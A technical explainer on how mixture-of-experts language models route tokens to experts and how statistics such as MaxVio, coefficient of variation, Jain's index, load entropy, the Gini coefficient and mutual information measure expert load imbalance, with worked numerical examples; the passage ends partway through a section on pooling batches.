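# Load and routing statistics as measures of expert imbalance in mixture-of-experts models

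## How a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, selects only a few experts to process each piece of input. Many of the largest language models use this design because it lets engineers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while the computation per word stays nearly constant. However, the router may send most of the input to a handful of experts and leave the others idle, a problem that ordinary networks don't have. Engineers therefore count how much input each expert receives and condense the counts into summary statistics.

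The idea of a gate that combines the outputs of several experts dates from 1991, according to Li's *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). At first, every expert processed every input, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) kept the weighted combination but ran only a few experts per input. Their language models had as many as 131,072 experts. Later groups added the same kind of layer to the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

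### Tokens and feed-forward layers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), a report on an open model of the same name, lists 4.06 trillion tokens for 3.53 trillion words in the model's training data, or about 1.15 tokens per word. The ratio was closer to 1.6 for program code.

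Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A Transformer revises these vectors in a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer mixes information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result to the original length. The block then adds this result to the incoming vector, which bypasses the feed-forward layer through a residual connection.

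A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single feed-forward network with N networks, called experts, and a router that selects k of them for each token. The experts are usually identical in shape but have different weights. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes a well-known example from Mistral AI, which has 32 layers with N = 8 experts each and uses k = 2. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an expert of this type as three weight matrices. At Mixtral's dimensions (4,096 by 14,336), each expert has about 176 million parameters. The experts therefore hold about 45 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters, though each token uses only 13 billion of the total.

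Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer has no connection with expert 3 in the next, and each layer has its own load statistics.

### One token, eight experts

For a token with vector $x$, the output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of k selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i, and the gate weight $g_i(x)$ is the number that multiplies this output before the layer adds everything up. The experts outside $S(x)$ never run, which is where the saving comes from.

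To find $S(x)$ and the gate weights, the router first multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix with one row per expert. This gives one score $h_i$ per expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, the router probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}.$$

The router then keeps the k experts with the highest scores and discards the rest. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes this top-k rule as the de facto standard in modern language models. Here is the calculation for one made-up token, with N = 8 and k = 2:

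| Expert | Score | Router probability | Gate weight, rescaled | Gate weight, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.086 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.385 | 0.622 | 0.385 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.141 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.233 | 0.378 | 0.233 |
| 7 | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |

The router selects experts 3 and 6, which have the highest scores. The table has two columns of gate weights because models compute them differently. Mixtral applies the softmax only to the two highest scores, so its gate weights always sum to 1. OLMoE applies it to the scores of all 64 experts, selects eight, and uses their probabilities without rescaling them. In the example, weights computed this way sum to 0.618, and they would sum to less for a token whose probabilities were spread more evenly across the experts.

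For simplicity, suppose that vectors have two entries, expert 3 outputs (1, −2) and expert 6 outputs (4, 1). With rescaled weights, the layer output is 0.622 × (1, −2) + 0.378 × (4, 1) = (2.13, −0.87). Without rescaling, it is (1.32, −0.54), which points in the same direction but is shorter. The block adds the layer output to the token's vector and passes the sum on.

Rescaling fails when k = 1 because the single gate weight always equals 1, so training cannot adjust the router through it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) routes each token to one expert and keeps the unscaled probability as the gate weight so that training can still adjust the router. Shazeer and colleagues had earlier conjectured that a router needs to compare at least two experts to learn.

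Current models use the same procedure at a larger scale, with some changes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 routed experts per token, according to the report *Kimi K3* (2026). An even share of the load is therefore about 0.11% per expert, compared with 12.5% in Mixtral. Its router, as *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes it, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that maps each score to the range from 0 to 1 independently of the others. The router adds a correction bias to each expert's result, selects the 16 experts with the highest biased values, and computes gate weights from the unbiased ones. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese developer, uses a third function, and in its first few layers a fixed hash of the token's identity determines the experts instead of a learned choice.

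Engineers use the bias to steer tokens towards underused experts, which affects how one should read a record of assignments. In the example above, a bias of 0.6 on expert 5 would raise its score from 1.0 to 1.6, so it would be chosen instead of expert 6, even though expert 6 has the higher score without the bias. The rescaled gate weights, which ignore the bias, would be 0.731 for expert 3 and 0.269 for expert 5. Expert 5 would therefore appear in the log partly because it had been idle before.

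### Shared experts, capacity and dropped tokens

Some models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced them to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. Kimi K3 has two shared experts, and OLMoE has none. Load statistics normally cover only the routed experts, because all shared experts have the same load by design.

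Expert capacity is the maximum number of tokens that one expert processes in a batch. The explainer *Training MoE Right* gives it as the even load, $kT/N$ for a batch of T tokens, times a capacity factor that leaves headroom. With 1,000 tokens, N = 8, k = 2 and a factor of 1.25, each expert can take 312 assignments. If the router sends 400 tokens to expert 3, then 88 overflow and are called dropped tokens. Expert 3 does not process them, and the residual connection carries their vectors forward. Fedus and colleagues typically saw under 1% of tokens dropped. OLMoE and many other recent models have no such limit. In models that do, a log of the router's choices overstates how many tokens the busiest experts processed.

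### Why engineers watch the load

One reason to balance load across experts is speed. A large model does not fit on one processor, so engineers spread the experts over many, and each token goes to the processor that holds its expert. The layer cannot finish until its busiest processor does. Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts and no balancing measures, and the most loaded expert received 17.8 times the average load, or about 7% of all assignments, compared with 0.4% under an even split. If every expert had its own processor and time grew in proportion to tokens, the average processor would be idle for about 94% of the time spent on expert computation.

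In practice, several experts usually share a processor. *GC-MoE K3* considers Kimi K3 spread over 8, 16 or 32 processors, with 112, 56 or 28 experts on each. When a popular expert shares a processor with unpopular ones, the load across processors may still be close to even. For this reason, Dai and colleagues argue that strict balance between individual experts is unnecessary for speed, and that forcing it harms the model. They gave more weight to balance between processors than between experts.

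The other reason to watch the load is training. Training adjusts each expert by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to its weights would lower the model's loss (its prediction error). By the chain rule, the signal that reaches a selected expert carries the gate weight as a factor:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i(x)} = g_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}.$$

An expert outside the top k has a gate weight of zero, so it is not trained on that token. This creates a feedback loop. Early in training, chance differences in the scores send more tokens to some experts, which then improve faster. Training the router then raises their scores, because this lowers the loss, and they receive still more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to converge on the same few experts for every input. They called the imbalance "self-reinforcing" and credited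 David Eigen and co-authors with describing it in 2013. In the end state, called routing collapse, a few experts receive nearly all tokens and the rest are hardly trained.

In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) studied whether collapse is permanent, using a simplified model where all experts contribute in proportion to their router probability. A suppressed probability rises slowly even when the gradient favours it, because the softmax multiplies the gradient by factors that shrink with the probability. If there are two experts and the neglected one has a constant advantage $A$, its probability $p$ grows at a rate of about $2Ap^2$ while $p$ is small. The time to recover is therefore inversely proportional to the starting probability, so recovering from 0.001 takes roughly ten times as long as from 0.01. When the experts also learn, at any fixed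 positive rate, the probabilities in this model eventually settle above zero, so collapse can last very long but isn't permanent.

That reassurance probably doesn't fully apply to top-k routing. In the simplified model, a neglected expert always receives a little gradient. Under top-k routing, it receives none from a token sent to other experts, even if it narrowly missed the top k, so a positive router probability does little for an expert that is never selected.

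### Three meanings of imbalance

When engineers call a layer imbalanced, they may mean that its experts have uneven assignment, uneven training signal, or uneven effects on the output. These are different kinds of imbalance, though they often occur together. The feedback loop above shows how uneven assignment can produce an uneven training signal.

The load share $q_i$ is the fraction of all token assignments in a layer that go to expert i, and assignment is uneven when the load shares differ. Xu and colleagues point out that the totals over all inputs can be balanced even when each input's probability is concentrated on very few experts, provided that different inputs concentrate on different experts.

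An expert's training signal depends on its gate weights as well as the number of tokens it receives. Shazeer and colleagues noted that one expert may receive a few examples with large weights and another many examples with small ones. If one expert gets 100 tokens at an average gate weight of 0.9 and another gets 300 at 0.3, their loads differ by a factor of three, but both have a total gate weight of 90. They then receive similar amounts of gradient if the errors on their tokens are similar in size.

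An expert's effect on the output also depends on what the expert computes, which a record of assignments does not show. In the worked example, expert 6 had a smaller gate weight than expert 3, but its weighted output has length 1.56 against 1.39 for expert 3 because its unweighted output vector is longer. The record also does not show whether later layers amplify that contribution or make little use of it, or whether a different expert would have supplied nearly the same vector.

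*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that unselected experts contribute no output, so with the parameters fixed, the loss on a token depends only on its route. A dead expert, one that no token in the sample selects, therefore adds nothing to the output on that sample, though it may still matter for other text. If an expert's load is above zero, the load alone doesn't determine how much the expert affects the output.

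Load shares, and the concentration indices that summarise them, directly measure how unevenly a layer assigns tokens to experts. That may be all an engineer needs to plan hardware. Someone deciding which experts to delete, or whether an unevenly loaded layer is wasting its parameters, needs to know how the experts affect the output, so token counts are useful for those decisions only as far as they indicate such effects.

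## Indices of uneven load and what each one responds to

A single layer of Kimi K3 has 896 load shares, and any index that reduces them to one number loses some of the detail. The formulas are easier to read after a change of scale. The utilisation ratio of expert i is its load divided by the mean load:

$$u_i = N q_i.$$

The ratio of an expert's load to its fair share is 1 if the expert receives exactly its share, 2 if it receives twice its share, and 0 if it is dead. The ratios in a layer always average 1, so if one expert is above 1, at least one other must be below 1. Training software such as NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.moe.load_balance_metrics* logs these ratios directly.

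### The busiest and the idlest experts

Maximum violation, or MaxVio, describes only the busiest expert. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced it as the busiest expert's load minus the mean load, divided by the mean load. In terms of utilisation ratios,

$$\text{MaxVio} = \max_i u_i - 1 = N \max_i q_i - 1.$$

The busiest expert's load in excess of the average, divided by the average, is 0 when the load is even. It was 16.8 in the unbalanced model of Shazeer and colleagues, where the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load.

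MaxVio does not measure how the remaining load is spread. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) points out that a router can therefore look balanced while some of its experts receive very few tokens. The paper also reports the fraction of experts whose utilisation ratio is below 0.01, which it counts as dead, and the fraction below 0.25, which it counts as under-trained. NVIDIA counts an expert as dead only if it received no tokens, so the two definitions can give different dead-expert fractions for the same layer.

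The load on the busiest experts and the load on the least-used ones can change by very different amounts. Hou and Yurtsever continued training OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, on program code. At the end of training, MaxVio averaged 5.83 without any balancing and 4.43 with a load-balancing loss, about a quarter less. The fraction of under-trained experts was 29.1% without balancing and 1.56% with the loss, or about 298 and 16 of the model's 1,024 experts. Another run with the same loss first trained the model on a mixture closer to its original data. It ended with nearly the same MaxVio, 4.51, but 6.93% of its experts, about 71, were under-trained.

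### Coefficient of variation and Jain's index

The coefficient of variation (CV) uses every expert's load. It is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. Since the utilisation ratios have a mean of 1, it is simply their standard deviation:

$$\text{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-1)^2}.$$

Even load gives 0. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N raises the value by 7% for 8 experts and 0.4% for 128.

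Expanding the square gives a useful identity. The sum of $(u_i-1)^2$ equals the sum of $u_i^2$ minus N, because the ratios add up to N. Substituting $u_i = Nq_i$ then gives

$$\text{CV}^2 = N\sum_i q_i^2 - 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2} = \frac{N}{1+\text{CV}^2}.$$

The sum of squared shares is the probability that two assignments, drawn at random with replacement, went to the same expert. Its reciprocal $N_2$ is an effective number of experts. If s experts split the load equally and the rest are idle, each active expert has a share of 1/s, the squares add up to 1/s, and $N_2$ equals s.

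Dividing $N_2$ by N gives Jain's fairness index, which predates the modern use of mixture-of-experts layers by decades. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*, wanted to measure how evenly a computer network serves its users. For allocations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ they proposed

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{1}{1+\text{CV}^2}.$$

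Jain and colleagues illustrate their index by dividing 20 dollars among 100 people. If everyone gets 20 cents, the index is 1. If ten people get 2 dollars each and the others get nothing, it is 0.10, the fraction of people who got anything. The squared CV in that case is 9, which they considered hard to interpret. They noted that other powers in place of the square would also give an index between 0 and 1, but only the square makes it equal to the fraction of people who got anything.

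For a fixed number of experts, CV, Jain's index and $N_2$ carry the same information. All three rank layers in the same order from most to least balanced, and plotting them together shows one curve on different scales. Papers sometimes rename Jain's index. *How to Loop MoE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports it as "load balance" with the symbol $B_2$.

### Entropy and the other effective number

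Load entropy comes from information theory:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i,$$

where a dead expert contributes 0. It measures how unpredictable the destination of an assignment is if one knows only the load shares. It reaches its maximum, ln N, when all shares are equal. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, as Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) do in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, which puts the maximum for 128 experts at 7 bits. Normalised load entropy, H / ln N, does not depend on the base and equals 1 for an even load. (Per-token routing entropy applies the same formula to the router's probabilities for a single token and measures something else, the router's confidence.)

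exp(H) is another effective number of experts. Like $N_2$, it equals s when s experts share the load equally and the rest are idle. For other loads it is larger than $N_2$, because $N_2$ squares the shares, which gives more weight to large ones. NVIDIA logs exp(H)/N as "expert diversity".

The effective number is often easier to interpret than the normalised entropy, which compresses large differences because it compares logarithms. With 128 experts, a normalised entropy of 0.75 means 5.25 bits, or an effective number of only 38, though 0.75 sounds like a mild imbalance. Bar Joseph and colleagues measured entropies of 5.0 to 5.5 bits in most layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alibaba's open model with 128 experts per layer and k = 8.

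### Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. For load shares it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|q_i - q_j|.$$

The Gini coefficient G is 0 when load is even. For any load, the utilisation ratios of two experts picked at random, with replacement, differ by 2G on average. Bar Joseph and colleagues compute the same coefficient from sorted token counts, which is faster. Wang, Ma and colleagues divide by 2(N − 1) instead of 2N, so that the coefficient reaches exactly 1 if one expert receives everything. The difference is noticeable in layers with few experts, so a reader comparing Gini values from two papers needs to check the denominator.

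### Two loads that the indices rank differently

Suppose a layer has N = 8 experts and two possible loads. In load A, one expert has a share of 0.30 and the other seven have 0.10 each. In load B, seven experts have a share of 1/7 each and the eighth has none.

| Index | Load A | Load B | More even by this index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utilisation ratio | 2.40 | 1.14 | B |
| Lowest utilisation ratio | 0.80 | 0 | A |
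| Dead-expert fraction | 0 | 0.125 | A |
| MaxVio | 1.40 | 0.14 | B |
| CV | 0.53 | 0.38 | B |
| Jain's index | 0.781 | 0.875 | B |
| $N_2$ | 6.25 | 7.00 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.175 | 0.125 | B |
| Normalised load entropy | 0.949 | 0.936 | A |
| exp(H) | 7.19 | 7.00 | A |

For load A, the squared shares add up to 0.09 + 7 × 0.01 = 0.16, so $N_2$ = 1/0.16 = 6.25 and CV² = 8 × 0.16 − 1 = 0.28. For load B, they add up to 1/7, so $N_2$ = 7 and CV² = 8/7 − 1 = 0.143. The entropy is 1.973 for A and ln 7 = 1.946 for B, since seven experts share B's load equally.

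By MaxVio, CV and the Gini coefficient, B is the more even load, even though one of its experts is dead. Entropy gives the opposite order. To see why, it helps to write CV² and the entropy's shortfall from its maximum as averages over experts:

$$\text{CV}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i-1)^2, \qquad \ln N - H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(u_i\ln u_i - u_i + 1\right).$$

An expert adds nothing to either index if its load equals its fair share, and a positive amount otherwise. In CV², the busy expert of load A, at 2.4 times its fair share, adds 1.4² = 1.96 to the sum, while the dead expert of load B adds 1. In the entropy shortfall, the busy expert adds 0.70 and the dead expert again adds 1. The remaining experts add little to either sum.

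The two formulas therefore weigh overload against starvation differently. In CV², a dead expert counts as much as an expert at twice its fair share. In entropy, it counts as much as one at e ≈ 2.72 times its fair share. The two indices disagree about this pair because the busy expert in load A lies between these values. Economists call the entropy shortfall the Theil index, and half of CV² belongs to the same family of inequality measures but gives more weight to high incomes.

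The Gini coefficient depends on the gaps in utilisation ratio between pairs of experts. In both loads, seven pairs differ and all other pairs are equal. Where they differ, the gap is 1.6 in load A and 1.14 in load B, so A has the higher coefficient. MaxVio depends only on the highest ratio, so the dead expert affects it only by slightly raising the load of the other experts, which receive its missing tokens.

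Effective numbers show the same pattern. Two more are the number of live experts, which gives every live expert equal weight, and $1/\max_i q_i$, which depends only on the busiest expert and equals N/(1 + MaxVio). For load A, the number of live experts, exp(H), $N_2$ and $1/\max_i q_i$ are 8, 7.19, 6.25 and 3.33. All four are 7 for load B. A therefore looks better than B by the first two numbers and worse by the last two, which put more weight on the busiest expert.

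Entropy is the index most sensitive to small changes in the load of a nearly idle expert. If 1% of all assignments in load B move from one live expert to the dead one, normalised entropy rises from 0.936 to 0.953, which is above the value for load A. The CV falls from 0.378 to 0.349, the Gini coefficient falls only from 0.125 to 0.1225, and MaxVio does not change. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses such functions as training targets, explains that the slope of the entropy function contains the logarithm of the expert's share, which grows without limit in magnitude as the share approaches zero, while the slope of the squared function is proportional to the share.

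Entropy does not reliably detect dead experts. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and k = 8. In one load, eight experts take half of all assignments and the other 120 share the rest equally, so no expert is dead. In another, 72 experts share all assignments equally and 56 are dead. Normalised entropy is 0.850 for the first load and 0.881 for the second, so it ranks the load with 56 dead experts as more even. The eight busy experts each have eight times their fair share, well above the 2.72 times at which an overloaded expert lowers entropy as much as a dead one.

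These two loads have the same Gini coefficient, 0.4375. Bar Joseph and colleagues write that entropy and the Gini coefficient can diverge when a few experts are heavily overloaded and the rest share the remaining load evenly. They expect moderate entropy but a high Gini coefficient in that case. Load A fits this pattern when compared with load B. In the 128-expert layer, the overload is heavier and the divergence goes the other way, with lower entropy at the same Gini coefficient.

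To test whether the indices can disagree about two loads of the same N, the experts in each load are sorted from idlest to busiest and their shares are added up from the bottom. If the m idlest experts hold at least as much in one load as in the other for every m, every index in the table above ranks that load as more even or calls a tie. The fraction of experts below a threshold such as 0.25 can break this rule. For example, if two experts with utilisation ratios of 0 and 0.4 both move to 0.2, the load becomes more even, but the number of under-trained experts rises from one to two. Loads A and B don't meet the condition, because the idlest expert has 0.10 in A and nothing in B, but the seven idlest together have 0.70 in A and 0.857 in B. Choosing an index in such cases means deciding whether the idlest or the busiest experts matter more.

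### Limits that top-k routing imposes

The indices cannot take every value that their formulas allow. A router with top-k selection picks k different experts for each token, so T tokens produce kT assignments, of which a single expert can receive at most T. Hence

$$q_i \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The other limits follow because no load share $q_i$ can exceed 1/k. Each $q_i^2$ is at most $q_i/k$, so the squared shares add up to at most 1/k. $N_2$ therefore cannot fall below k, Jain's index cannot fall below k/N, and CV cannot exceed $\sqrt{N/k-1}$. For every live expert, $-\ln q_i$ is at least ln k. H is the average of these values weighted by load share, so it is also at least ln k, and normalised load entropy cannot fall below ln k / ln N. MaxVio cannot exceed N/k − 1, and the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1 − k/N, or (N − k)/(N − 1) in the version that Wang, Ma and colleagues use.

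A load reaches all of these limits together, when the router selects the same k experts for every token. The following values would therefore indicate total collapse in four models:

| Index | General limit | Mixtral (N = 8, k = 2) | OLMoE (N = 64, k = 8) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (N = 128, k = 8) | Kimi K3 (N = 896, k = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxVio, highest | N/k − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 55 |
| CV, highest | √(N/k − 1) | 1.73 | 2.65 | 3.87 | 7.42 |
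| Gini coefficient, highest | 1 − k/N | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.982 |
| Normalised load entropy, lowest | ln k / ln N | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.408 |
| Jain's index, lowest | k/N | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.018 |

Descriptions of these scales often assume k = 1. NVIDIA gives 1/N as the expert diversity of a layer that sends all tokens to a single expert, and Bar Joseph and colleagues describe a Gini coefficient near 1 the same way. In a layer with 128 experts and k = 8, each token goes to eight experts, so expert diversity cannot fall below 8/128 = 0.063, eight times NVIDIA's value for collapse.

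### Why values from differently shaped layers do not compare

As the table shows, the same normalised load entropy can indicate different degrees of imbalance in different models. A value of 0.5 means total collapse in OLMoE, with eight of the 64 experts receiving all the tokens. In Mixtral, where the lowest possible value is 0.333, it means that the effective number of experts is 2.8 out of eight.

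*Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) compares balancing methods in two models and lists the average MaxVio for each of eight layers. With an auxiliary balancing loss, the mean over the layers is about 1.12 for the model with 16 experts and k = 4, and about 2.40 for the one with 64 experts and k = 8. These are similar fractions of the highest possible values, 37% of 3 for the smaller model and 34% of 7 for the larger. The fractions are the better comparison of how close each router is to collapse. The raw values are more useful for comparing delays when each expert has its own processor, because the other processors wait for the busiest one, which has 2.1 times the average load in the smaller model and 3.4 times in the larger.

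MaxVio can be hard to compare across models with different numbers of experts, even when its upper limit is the same. Hou and Yurtsever trained models with 16, 32 and 64 experts and activated one eighth of them in each, so MaxVio could not exceed 7. In runs without balancing that switched from books to program code, it ended at 4.44 with 16 experts, 5.13 with 32 and 6.08 with 64. Some of this increase may reflect greater imbalance, but the largest of 64 varying loads also tends to be further from the mean than the largest of 16.

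Chance variation also depends on the layer's shape. If a router picks k of the N experts uniformly at random for each token, the squared CV of the counts from T tokens is (N/k − 1)/T on average. For 1,000 tokens, this gives a CV of about 0.05 in a layer with Mixtral's shape and 0.23 in one with Kimi K3's. A CV of 0.2 would therefore be clear evidence of imbalance in the Mixtral-shaped layer but no evidence of it in the Kimi K3-shaped one.

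Normalised entropy has the further problem that it rises with N even when the pattern of unevenness stays the same. Splitting every expert in load A into two that each receive half of its assignments, and doubling k, leaves CV, MaxVio, Jain's index and the Gini coefficient as defined above unchanged. But normalised entropy rises from 0.949 to 0.962, and after repeated splitting into 1,024 experts it would be 0.985. The ratio exp(H)/N remains 0.899 throughout, so it is the better choice for comparing loads with different N. Wang, Ma and colleagues are cautious with Jain's index and compare its absolute values only between layers of equal shape.

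### What training software reports, and for which purpose

In its brief mode, NVIDIA's module logs the mean, median, minimum and maximum of the layers' CVs, along with expert diversity and the dead-expert fraction. It also logs the quartiles, minimum and maximum of the utilisation ratios across all experts in the model, and identifies the five most used and five least used experts. The detailed mode adds values for each layer. The module does not list MaxVio or the Gini coefficient, but subtracting 1 from the highest utilisation ratio gives the MaxVio of the worst layer.

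Papers use different indices of uneven load. Wang, Gao and colleagues report MaxVio, Chen and colleagues plot the Gini coefficient next to the highest and lowest expert load, and Bar Joseph and colleagues combine load entropy with the Gini coefficient and a count of active experts.

MaxVio is the right index for processor delay, computed over processors if several experts share one. Suppose load A runs on four processors with two experts each. The processor shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so MaxVio is 0.6 instead of 1.4. If time grows in proportion to tokens, the average processor is idle for 37.5% of the expert computation, compared with 58% if each expert has its own processor. *Function Over Form* (2026) also computes MaxVio over processors, but takes the largest deviation in either direction, so an underused processor can determine the value. With load B on the same four processors,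 this version gives 0.43, because the processor with the dead expert is 43% below the mean, while the busiest is 14% above it.

Hou and Yurtsever also show how to convert MaxVio into a related index by Thérien and colleagues, the largest fraction of a layer's tokens that goes to one expert. This fraction equals (MaxVio + 1)k/N, which is 0.6 for load A with k = 2.

The most direct evidence of starvation is the lowest utilisation ratios and the fraction of experts whose ratio is below a threshold. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. In the earlier example, the dead expert of load B received 1% of all assignments, which gave it a utilisation ratio of 0.08, or 8% of the tokens it would get under an even split. Neither NVIDIA's nor Hou and Yurtsever's count of dead experts includes it, but it falls below the threshold of 0.25.

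Any of CV, Jain's index, exp(H)/N and the Gini coefficient can measure overall concentration, as long as N and k stay fixed and the reader knows whether the index gives more weight to heavily or lightly loaded experts. A more even load does not necessarily mean better routing. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B without retraining the model. More noise generally lowered the CV of the load across layers, but it also sent tokens to unsuitable experts. At comparable response diversity, the model's answers were often less accurate than with ordinary sampling of output tokens.

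## How the choice of what to count changes the reading

The indices above are all calculated from load shares, so the same model can look balanced or unbalanced depending on which tokens are included and whether load is measured by counting selections or summing gate weights. Other statistics with similar names measure how strongly the router prefers the experts it selects, not their load.

### One token or all tokens

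"Routing entropy" can refer to at least two quantities. In *MoRE* (2026), it is the normalised load entropy of a layer over the whole training set, so a high value means an even load. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also uses load entropy, but computes it separately for each language and averages it over layers. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) instead uses the entropy of a single token's expert scores. A high value of this entropy is undesirable because the router hardly distinguishes between the experts and may easily change its selection. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting "local" expert usage per sample and "global" usage over the validation set.

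An identity connects the two kinds of entropy. Let $p(x)$ be the router probabilities for token $x$, and let $P$ be their average over T tokens, the mean router probabilities. Then

$$H(P) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_x H(p(x)) + I, \qquad I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_x\sum_i p_i(x)\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{P_i}.$$

$I$ is the mutual information between token and expert. If the router drew an expert at random from its probabilities, $I$ would be the average reduction in uncertainty about the expert from knowing the token. The identity follows from splitting the logarithm into $\ln p_i(x) - \ln P_i$, where the first part averages to minus the mean per-token entropy and the second to $H(P)$. $I$ is never negative, and it is zero only if every token has the same router probabilities. *ModuleFormer* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and, more recently, *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) use the two entropies as training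 targets, raising $H(P)$ and lowering the mean per-token entropy.

Here are three routers with four experts each. The values are in bits, so the maximum entropy is 2.

| Router | Router probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average per-token entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and spread | Each token puts all its probability on one expert, and each expert is the choice of a quarter of the tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 |
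| Indifferent | Every token gives each expert 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Collapsed | Every token puts all its probability on expert 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Per-token entropy is 0 both for a confident router, which sends each token to one expert but spreads tokens evenly across experts, and for a collapsed router, which sends every token to the same expert. The entropy of the average routing distribution is the same for the confident router and an indifferent one, which gives every expert equal probability on each token. Mutual information distinguishes the confident router from the other two but has the same value for both of those, so it is best to report both entropies.

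The collapsed case has occurred in practice. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, trained one model on both images and text. With standard balancing losses, the router's choice of experts kept changing. Adding a loss that lowers the per-token entropy of text tokens concentrated each token's routing probabilities, but the router sent all text tokens to the same expert, which ran out of capacity and dropped many of them. Adding another loss, which raises the entropy of the routing probabilities averaged over text tokens, spread the text over several experts and kept each token's probabilities concentrated.

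Real routers can also be close to the indifferent case while their load looks balanced. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained looped models, which send each token through the same block of layers several times. In one with 64 experts, normalised load entropy was 0.975, but per-token entropy averaged 89% of its maximum. The entropy of the average routing distribution cannot exceed 6 bits, so the mutual information averaged at most 11% of that, or about 0.64 bits.

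The identity applies to router probabilities, but load shares can behave differently. Suppose expert 1 has a probability of 0.2503 for every token and the other three have 0.2499 each. The entropy of the average probabilities is almost exactly 2 bits, but a router with k = 1 sends every token to expert 1, so the load entropy is 0.

Splitting load entropy into mutual information and per-token entropy can separate confident from indifferent routing only if the log includes the router's probabilities as well as its selections. With selections alone, each of a token's k assignments gets equal weight, so the per-token entropy is always ln k, however confident the router was. The mutual information is then just the load entropy minus that constant.

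*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the identity based on squared probabilities. In that version, the mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio of $N_2$ for the average probabilities to the corresponding effective number of experts per token. The ratio is 4/1 for the confident router, 4/4 for the indifferent one and 1/1 for the collapsed one.

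High mutual information does not prove that the experts do different things. With k = 1, a fixed hash of the token's identity, like the one in the first layers of DeepSeek-V4, would reach the maximum if it spread tokens evenly, even if all experts had identical weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues likewise point out that routing can be balanced and confident even when experts compute the same function.

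### Which tokens to pool

Suppose a layer has eight experts. A batch of program code uses experts 1 to 4 evenly, and an equally large batch of prose uses experts 5 to 8 evenly. Jain's index is 0.5 in each batch. In the combined counts, every expert has a share of 1/8 and the index is 1.

The entropy identity also holds with batches in place of tokens. The load entropy of the pooled sample equals the average load entropy of the batches, weighted by size, plus the mutual information between batch and expert. In the example, the pooled entropy of 3 bits is the 2-bit average plus the 1 bit that knowing whether a token is code or prose provides about its expert. The pooled entropy is therefore never lower than the weighted average, and it is higher whenever the batches use different experts.

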